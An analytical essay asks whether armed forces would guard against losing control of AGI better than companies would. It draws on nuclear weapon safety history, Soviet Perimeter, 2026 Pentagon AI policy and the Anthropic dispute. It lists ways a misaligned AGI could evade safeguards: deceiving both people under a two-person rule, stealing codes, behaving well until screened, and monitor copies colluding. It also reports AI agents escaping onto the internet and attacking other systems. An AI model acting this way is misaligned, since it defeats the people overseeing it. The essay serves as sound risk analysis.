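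A weapon that ignores orders is useless or even dangerous to its owners, so they should refuse to accept one, and a defence ministry has a motive to look for disobedience. But a misaligned AGI could obey every order until it was strong enough to refuse, and until then it would look like an excellent weapon. Armed forces also use some weapons that they can't call back. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, mention torpedoes that steer themselves towards a sound. Navies have fired these since the Second World War, and commanders can accept them because one torpedo can do only limited damage.

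Armed forces have long experience with catastrophic hazards. They guard nuclear warheads and run submarine reactors, and AI companies have no comparable experience. However, armed forces learned much of what they know about handling these hazards from accidents, and luck may explain part of their safety record.

Finally, a ministry has no investors to please and doesn't have to release a product, so it could keep an AGI in the laboratory until its testers were satisfied. In peacetime this may be its biggest advantage over a company. Under the threat of war, though, the ministry is also under pressure to move quickly, and it can start to depend on an AGI without ever releasing it.

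The premise about practice is the easiest to check, because the American government has declassified many records of its nuclear accidents.

### How to keep a bomb from going off

According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never at any other time. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

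Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Everyone with access goes through a security investigation, a medical check and an interview, and officials keep reassessing them. A coded lock called a permissive action link stops anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that developed these locks, first called them "prescribed" action links, then switched to "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive and they hoped to appease the military.

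Other safeguards are inside the bomb. Modern American weapons enclose the parts needed for a nuclear explosion in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Electricity can reach those parts only through two switches called stronglinks. One lets it through after receiving a particular pattern of long and short pulses, which a person has to enter because the weapon doesn't store it. The other does so when sensors detect the expected flight path. A fierce enough fire could destroy the barrier, so designers add a weaklink, a part that the bomb needs in order to explode and that fails before the barrier does, which leaves the bomb unable to detonate.

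The American requirements also limit the chance of a nuclear explosion before anyone sends the arming signals. It must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

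The two halves of the always/never rule conflict, because anything that can block an accidental explosion might also block an intended one. Until the late 1950s, American crews used the safest arrangement, keeping a bomb's nuclear material apart from its explosives and combining them only when they needed the weapon. The armed forces then adopted sealed weapons, which were ready for use at once but much harder to make safe. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a 1958 paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". That year, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". But a 1959 Sandia study described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

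It is also easier to test whether a weapon will work than whether it will stay safe. US Strategic Command tests the whole process of using a weapon, from sending the order to releasing the weapon, and requires annual reports on the results, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that engineers cannot establish safety this way, because no number of destroyed bombs would cover every possible accident. Bostrom made the same point about AI developers.

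### Goldsboro, 1961

In the early 1960s the US Air Force kept B-52 bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 the right wing of one of these bombers failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft broke up, and its two Mark 39 bombs fell out. Each had a yield of about four megatons.

A Mark 39 was supposed to need two deliberate acts by the crew before it could explode. They had to pull out a pin, using a cord that ran to the cockpit, and turn a switch from "safe" to "armed". Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a formerly classified review from 1987 that explains what happened to the bomb that came closer to exploding:

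1. As the aircraft twisted apart, the distortion of the weapons bay pulled out the pin.
2. The bomb fell free, which pulled out a cable and started its generator.
3. Switches that sense air pressure operated, the parachute opened, the timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. The bomb hit the ground and sent the signal to fire.

Only the switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. In an internal film that Wellerstein describes, Sandia's engineers said that switches of this type had operated by accident in about 30 other incidents.

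The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also happened to break the contacts that the bomb needed to fire. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, said in 1963 that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance".

General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, had complained about the cords two years earlier because he thought another arrangement would work better in operations. The Air Force was already planning to remove them when the bomber crashed. In this case, the change Power wanted for readiness would also have made the bombs safer.

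### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations that do dangerous work with very few disasters, such as the crews of aircraft carriers. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features the theory credits for their success, including backup channels, constant training, a strong safety culture, learning from near misses, and authority for the people closest to a danger to act on it. Armed forces have most of these features, so the theory supports the argument that they are more careful about losing control.

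The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. The political scientist Scott Sagan then compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He concluded in *The Limits of Safety* that backup systems, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not produced a safe arsenal, and that cover-ups and political manoeuvring had limited what people learned from near misses.

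In a conference paper with almost the same title, *Limits of safety*, Sagan warns that extra safety devices often bring hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause makes several devices fail at once. If a bomb has four devices that each fail in one accident in a hundred, and they fail independently, all four will fail in one accident in 100 million. But if one accident in ten is a mid-air break-up that makes three of the devices fail at once, all four will fail in about one accident in a thousand, which is 100,000 times as often.

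Goldsboro was roughly this kind of accident. Parker Jones, a Sandia expert, counted three failures among the bomb's four safety devices, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). Most of the devices were meant to detect that the bomb was falling towards a target, and a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft moves in nearly the same way.

The evidence about learning from accidents is mixed. Donnell credits the accidents of the 1960s with leading to the coded pulses and the weaklink, as high-reliability theory would predict. But the Air Force went on flying armed bombers around the clock for seven years after Goldsboro, and stopped only after two more crashes, in Spain and Greenland, scattered radioactive material. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but all four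 types remained a concern even after some improvements.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the findings of high-reliability research are much use for complex, high-risk systems. AGI would be an especially hard case, because an aircraft carrier's crew can learn from small mistakes over thousands of launches, but nobody will get that much practice at stopping an AGI from escaping. This objection also applies to companies, so Perrow's theory is mostly a reason to expect a smaller difference between armed forces and companies, and it gives no reason to think a company would do better.

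### What 81 years without an accidental detonation prove

There has been no accidental nuclear detonation since 1945. This is the most impressive fact in the military's favour, but it is weak statistical evidence.

If the chance of an accidental detonation is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − p) to the power *n*. To find a 95 percent upper bound, we look for the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

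(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 81 years the bound is 3 ÷ 81, or about 3.7 percent a year. The table shows why it isn't lower:

| True chance of a detonation each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

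The 81-year record rules out a risk of 10 percent a year but not 1 percent, which would make at least one detonation more likely than not over the same period. Eighty-one years is a short time for measuring the rate of a rare event. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without a detonation. In the late 1960s American officials set a standard of no more than one chance in a million a year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, and confirming that from the record alone would take three million years.

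Counting weapon-years instead of years gives the same bound for the whole arsenal. Ten thousand weapons kept for 81 years make 810,000 weapon-years, so the bound for a single weapon is 3.7 in a million per year. Multiplying that by ten thousand weapons gives 3.7 percent per year for the arsenal.

Another approach is to count accidents. Donnell reports 32 American accidents in which a weapon's ordinary explosive burned or detonated, or radioactive material escaped, and none caused even a partial nuclear explosion. That record puts an upper bound of about 9 percent on the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident, which is far above the official requirement of one in a million.

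The calculation also assumes that every year is an independent trial with the same risk, which is plainly false. In the early years, crews kept the nuclear material separate, so those years provide little evidence about sealed weapons. The most dangerous period was probably the decade or so before 1968, when sealed bombs without modern stronglinks were flying over the United States and Europe. Ten years without an accidental nuclear detonation, taken alone, give an upper bound on the risk of 26 percent a year. Weapons of the same design can also share a hidden flaw, in which case thousands of them stored safely provide much less evidence than thousands of independent trials would.

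This does not mean that the risk today is anywhere near 3.7 percent. Engineers know at what temperature a weaklink melts, and such knowledge is better evidence about modern weapons than the number of years without a detonation. But senior American officials made the mistake of treating the clean record as proof of safety. In the mid-1970s a formal review found that analysts could not calculate how unsafe a weapon would be in certain accidents. The officials decided that, since no weapon had gone off by accident, they could order more studies and improve the arsenal gradually.

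No company has caused an extinction, but nobody would be left to record one, so the absence of the worst disaster is almost no evidence of how careful either kind of developer is. This year's break-ins by AI models are better compared with the 32 nuclear accidents than with the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion. Armed forces still look more careful on that comparison, because their accidents were spread over decades and they built several independent barriers into their later weapons, but the difference is much smaller.

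### Would armed forces refuse a weapon they could not control?

Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine is an extreme test of this argument. In a 1960 book, excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn imagined a device costing perhaps $10 billion that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. No enemy could stop it, so in theory it would be a nearly perfect deterrent.

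Kahn wanted to show what was wrong with treating nuclear war as automatic and total. A Hudson Institute paper lists six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine is not controllable. If deterrence broke down, Kahn wrote, it would kill too many people "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. He had worried that some colonel would draw up a requirement for one, and was surprised that everybody rejected the idea.

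Kahn also thought that most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give way almost to the point of surrender, than buy such a machine. If he was right, governments consider extinction worse than defeat, and their enmity in the race models should be below 1.

But the Doomsday Machine was easy to reject because its only function was to kill everyone, whereas an AGI would offer victory along with an uncertain chance of disaster. Another reason Kahn gave for rejecting the machine was that the United States and the Soviet Union were both fairly satisfied with their place in the world. A government that felt it was losing might be willing to accept a more dangerous weapon.

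Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons, explaining that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He promised only that the country would never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. This difference is consistent with the argument for military caution, because biological weapons might spread by themselves.

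Still, the United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War before it gave them up. It lost fairly little by doing so because it had nuclear weapons, and an elected president made the decision. The Soviet armed forces kept their secret programme.

The Soviet Union also came closest to building something like Kahn's machine. Its leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. Its Perimeter system was meant to get the order through anyway, using missiles that would transmit launch commands directly to the silos. According to Podvig, the leaders would first have to send a preliminary command. A reserve command post could then order a launch, but only after confirming that nuclear weapons had exploded and that it had lost contact with the leadership and the main command centre. It is not known how much freedom the officers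 at the post had.

The version known as Dead Hand would have removed the officers. The missile engineer Viktor Surikov said in a 1993 interview that he and his subordinates designed an automatic trigger with sensors for earth tremors, light and radiation (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). The head of his institute and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin.

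Surikov's account is one man's memory, but Soviet documents also led Podvig to conclude that the automatic mode lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated in it. The interview gives no reason for Akhromeev's decision. An account on the political website Daily Kos (2009) attributes the retreat from full automation to a fear of leaving the launch decision to computers.

Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, two Russians familiar with Perimeter, told *Wired* magazine in a passage quoted by WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* that the system was supposed to restrain their own side, because a leader who was sure that the country could strike back even after losing Moscow would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film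 *Dr. Strangelove*, which makes fun of keeping such a machine secret. Secrecy would stop Perimeter from deterring the Americans, but the system could still calm the Soviet leaders who knew about it.

Perimeter is better evidence for military caution than the other two cases because the soldiers' view can be compared with the developers'. The engineers and industrial officials wanted the automatic trigger, and the soldiers who would have had to use it rejected it. A similar split could arise over AGI, with the developers more confident in their system than the officers who have to use it. However, the soldiers rejected only the automatic trigger. They accepted a system that could leave the decision about a nuclear war to a few officers in a bunker, and RAND still treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

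### Safeguards against a system that plans

The safeguards on nuclear weapons protect against accidents and disloyal people. An AGI that wanted to escape would be a different kind of threat, because it could study each safeguard and look for a way around it:

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What a misaligned AGI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | A careless or disloyal individual | Deceive both people |
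| Coded lock | Anyone without the code | Steal the code, or trick someone into entering it |
| Special pattern of pulses | Lightning, fire and short circuits | Learn the pattern and send it |
| Weaklink | Heat or shock that could defeat the locks | Avoid setting it off |
| Personnel screening | Unreliable staff | Behave well until it passes |

A thief or a spy could also try several of these things, so the safeguards offer some protection against an intelligent adversary. But a weapon doesn't help the thief steal it. With AGI, the system being contained would do the planning, and it might be cleverer than the people who built the safeguards. OpenAI's agents got around their safeguards on a small scale when they found a way onto the internet.

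Using one AI to watch another would not necessarily restore the two-person rule. The rule works because two people are unlikely to be disloyal at the same time and for the same reason. Two copies of one model could share a flaw that makes both fail together, which is called a common-mode failure. They could also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did.

A bomb also has an obvious safe state, doing nothing, and stays in it almost all the time, whereas an AGI has to act constantly to be useful. The AGI's version of the always/never rule would be to always obey lawful orders from its commanders and never do anything seriously harmful without their authorisation. No simple switch could enforce that rule, because the same skill in breaking into computers could be used for an authorised attack or an escape.

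The deepest difference between nuclear weapons and AGI is how well engineers can predict their behaviour. Donnell requires the safety of a bomb to rest on properties that engineers can identify, analyse and test, such as a melting point. Nobody knows of a similar property in a neural network that would guarantee safe goals. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that we don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so we can't be certain that its assessment of a situation is correct. The article is about using AI in nuclear decisions, but the problem is at least as serious when we are judging whether the AI itself is trustworthy.

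Some military habits would transfer to AGI better than the devices would. American designers must show that a bomb will stay safe even in accidents nobody has described in advance. Reviewers from outside the design organisation check their work. The Department of Energy is responsible for designing the weapons and the Pentagon for operating them, so the organisation that wants a weapon ready does not alone control whether it is safe. A company that builds, tests and sells its own model has no such separation of responsibilities unless it chooses to create one.

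A ministry would have to bring these habits to AGI deliberately, because its nuclear staff have them but not everyone who buys its software does. Maas and colleagues note that armed forces can expect more robustness from AI than ordinary consumers do, yet many armed forces lack clear ethics or safety standards for buying and developing it. If a ministry did apply the nuclear standard, today's methods could not meet it, and the ministry would have to leave the AGI unused or accept a weaker standard. The Joint Chiefs faced a milder form of that choice in 1958 and accepted the weaker standard when they put the sealed bombs on the aircraft.

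## What defence policy and officials say now

Since January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders have told staff to adopt new AI models faster, treat testing rules as possible obstacles and accept some risk for the sake of speed. This counts against the claim that armed forces are unusually careful about control. But other American rules require human judgement over the use of force and require AI that people can correct, and many people who work in national security think they could lose control of AI. Almost all of this policy concerns commercial models and current weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about how a defence ministry would build AGI.

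### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Several of his orders affect how carefully the department handles new systems:

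- The department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a primary criterion for buying them.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers", including any in testing, evaluation and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- Within 180 days, new AI contracts must allow the department "any lawful use" of the product.

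Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. In peacetime, a ministry's biggest advantage over a company may be its freedom to keep testing until it is satisfied, and this instruction removes much of that advantage.

Thirty days is a short time to find a serious flaw. Anthropic took months to notice that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. But the Pentagon's thirty days start at public release, when the company has already tested the model and thousands of outsiders are starting to. A newer model may also be safer than the one it replaces. The deadline would be much more worrying for a system the Pentagon had trained itself, because nobody else would have tested it.

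Hegseth did not define "alignment". If he used the word as AI safety researchers do, he meant that the department should accept some misaligned AI to avoid falling behind. In ordinary office use, the word means agreement between plans or departments, and he uses it that way elsewhere in the memorandum. For example, he describes his orders as "aligned with" the president's AI plan and wants older guidance brought into line with the new strategy. The sentences just before the disputed one concern learning speed and adoption rates, so he could have meant only that units should not wait until everybody agrees.

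The technical meaning is still plausible in a strategy about AI models, and it is the more natural reading for anyone who works on them. Even if Hegseth meant it that way, he was writing about the models of early 2026, whose mistakes people can usually correct. He may be right that a slightly unreliable assistant is better for an army than none. The same trade-off would be reckless for an AGI that nobody could switch off, and he did not tell officials at what level of capability they should stop accepting it.

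### Rules on human judgement

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that the directive also requires weapons to work as intended, operate only within a limited area, resist enemy tampering and let people end an attack.

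The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although people often think it does. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. Anyone who wanted to develop one had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The 2023 version still requires only "appropriate" judgement, so a commander who launches a weapon that then finds its own targets might satisfy it.

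Some officials seem to share the confusion. A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Noah Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

For AGI, the directive's exemptions matter more than this ambiguity. The Department of Defense exempted autonomous cyber capabilities and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. An AGI could write software, plan campaigns and break into enemy networks without ever firing a weapon. The directive would not cover these activities, even though they use the same skills an AGI would need to escape control.

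On 5 June, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, but in early December there was still no public sign of a new version. The Barrier Removal Board's power to waive requirements might extend to parts of the directive, because it is department policy and not a statute, but there is no evidence that the board has tried to waive any of it.

Gallego fears that a hurried update will weaken testing and lead to the deaths of American troops and foreign civilians. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to put the reliability of its weapons first. He would still like Congress to write the human role into law. The Senate's draft of this year's defence act would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and require the Pentagon to report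 incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But the draft also leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump's order to update the directive is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up their use of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to adoption.

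The memorandum is nevertheless more specific about control than Hegseth's strategy. Agencies must assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the last two terms come close to the concerns of AI safety researchers:

| Term | Definition in the memorandum | Closest idea in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Alignment |
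| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary | Avoiding loss of control |

Trump also told agencies to prioritize research on these properties. Like the nuclear safety standard, these definitions would rule out an AGI built with today's methods if agencies applied them strictly. But the requirement is that a system be *designed* to be controllable, which is easier to meet than a requirement that it actually be controllable. The memorandum sets no test that a system must pass, and outsiders cannot enforce it in court.

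The section on accountability makes commanders and the heads of agencies responsible for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy as AI becomes more capable. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the promises on civil liberties as lip service. Even if officials keep those promises, they have little to do with extinction. Holding officers responsible for accidents, like holding companies legally liable, can only discourage accidents that people survive.

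Another provision could make a misaligned system harder to stop. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a supplier that changes its mind during a war and from an enemy that might try to sabotage the system. But it also prevents the developer, which knows the model best, from shutting it down on its own authority, as OpenAI did when it stopped the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

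The memorandum also allows military development of AI. Agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can, but may develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. An official who wanted a secret military AGI could argue that the project met that condition.

### Who would test the systems

A promise that AI will be controllable gives little assurance unless someone independent checks it. At the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of that checking. Congress created it in 1983 so that the people buying a weapon would not be the only ones judging whether it worked. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46. He argued that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

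Some of the work may have been duplicated, and the armed services have their own test organisations, but those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons. Separating designers from operators was one of the nuclear practices most worth copying for AGI, and a smaller independent office makes that harder.

Trump's memorandum could restore some of the lost capacity. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also calls for an AI test range if money is available. The methods may be classified, in which case outside researchers could not judge whether they would detect a deceptive model.

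Recent orders on autonomous weapons show how fast the testers will have to work. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memorandum of 30 November on a new headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Its organisers want to nominate a commander by 7 January and begin operating by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws, they expect the secretary to delegate whatever powers he already has. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing. The command is a recent example of the Pentagon moving quickly to organise itself around a new technology, though a drone headquarters is very different from an AGI project.

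### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested what a military customer and a commercial developer would each accept when they disagreed about safety. The list of undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the best account of how it began.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security work. Anthropic allowed these users to do things its public terms restricted, including offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The public version of Claude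 has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not access, so the company had lost most of its ability to monitor the model before the dispute started.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two prohibitions.

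On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal.

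Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the attorney Joel Thayer argues that a company may refuse the government's business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument is serious because a commander who plans around a model needs to know that it will be available, and few people would want a company's executives to decide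 which operations go ahead. But it supports choosing another supplier more clearly than it supports punishing the first one.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Judge Rita Lin rules for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
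| 27 August | District court, California | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Two judges to one uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude |
| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In August, Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had dropped the main claim in its original risk assessment, that Anthropic had a back door into its models after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to believe because Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before declaring it a threat. She added that the Pentagon was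 free to choose its suppliers.

The appeals judges gave the Pentagon more latitude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude's continued use posed a security risk covered by a 2018 law on government purchasing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. The two courts applied different laws, so the exclusion stood despite Lin's ruling.

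The full appeals court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is some evidence against the idea that armed forces are more careful than developers. In the Soviet Union, officers rejected an automatic nuclear trigger that its engineers wanted. In this case, Claude's developer warned that Claude was not ready for a lethal use, and the Pentagon would not accept a contract that ruled that use out. The Pentagon may still have had no plan to give Claude control of weapons, and may have objected only to a company having a say in the matter.

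Hegseth wanted to be sure that nobody outside the chain of command could limit what the Pentagon did with a model. The risk of extinction depends more on another kind of control, whether the model would obey the chain of command at all. An organisation could fully secure the first kind and neglect the second, and the Pentagon removed a supplier that kept raising concerns about the second.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act may be the most important episode for AGI. If a government can compel a company to supply a model on the government's terms, it might also try to make the company change how it trains the next one. A commercial developer could then in effect become a military one without a new Manhattan Project. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided how far the law would let him go.

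### What people in national security expect

Official documents may not reflect what officials privately believe. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked people who work or have worked in national security about the risks of advanced AI. It published the results in September in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, supported the survey and was a partner in the project.

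The researchers invited 350 people and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July. About 87 percent of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. Respondents included military officers, civilian officials and academic experts. The researchers used a convenience sample, approaching people they could reach rather than selecting them at random.

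The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. Most expected something like AGI by 2032.

Yet most respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent. Someone who answered 33 percent to the first question and 1 percent to the second would have to think that no more than about 3 percent of losses of control end in extinction. Redwood Research's figure for extinction after an AI takeover was about 25 percent. The gap probably comes in part from the wording. An AI that escapes for a week and is then caught has operated outside human control, but people have not lost the ability to correct or stop it. Many respondents may have imagined something like the Hugging Face attack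 rather than a permanent takeover.

The survey closed the day before that attack became public, so the answers are not a reaction to the summer's incidents. Respondents might give higher figures now.

The survey's most quoted result is weaker than it looks. Only 56 of the 111 respondents answered both the question about the risk of an AI catastrophe and the one about how much risk they would accept. Of these, 61 percent, or about 34 people, put the risk at or above their own limit. In the foreword, Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan call this a majority of respondents, but it is less than a third of all 111. The 61 percent also includes anyone who gave the same figure for both, who might consider the present risk just acceptable.

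People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer a long survey about its dangers. If all 239 people who did not complete it would have put the chance of losing control below 10 percent, the share of invited people who put it at 10 percent or more would be 28 percent instead of 87 percent. If all of them would have put it at 10 percent or more, the share would be 96 percent. The true share is probably well inside that range, but the range covers only the people invited. More than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical of the officers who would run a military AGI project.

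Respondents also supported strict limits on what AI may do:

| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| A human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous military action | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The last two rows resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to give up. They had less support than the others, but just over half of respondents would have agreed with the company's position, at least in outline.

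The survey is reasonable evidence that loss of control is a familiar worry among American national security experts, including people with long government careers. That supports part of the argument for military caution, because an organisation is unlikely to guard against a danger that none of its people believe in. The survey is much weaker evidence about how the Pentagon would behave. The Pentagon's "speed wins" strategy was in force throughout the survey, respondents answered confidentially and for themselves, and the figures combine serving officials with people who left years ago.

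The respondents doubted that their institutions were ready. They agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems, and that nobody has a mechanism for acting on a warning sign of lost control. When asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits and restore safe behaviour, 26 percent thought this would be difficult or impossible, and 48 percent said it would depend entirely on how the system was set up.

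Staff at AI companies also worry about control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention that more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, but their employers kept building it. It is impossible to tell whether company staff or defence officials worry more without a survey that puts the same questions to both, and finding out which group would act on its worries would be harder.

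### Chinese military views

There is little evidence about how the Chinese military views controlling AI. China's government has endorsed human control in general terms to foreign audiences. In a position paper submitted to the United Nations in December 2021, it called on countries to make military AI safer and more controllable and to keep weapons under human control. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese officers would do under pressure.

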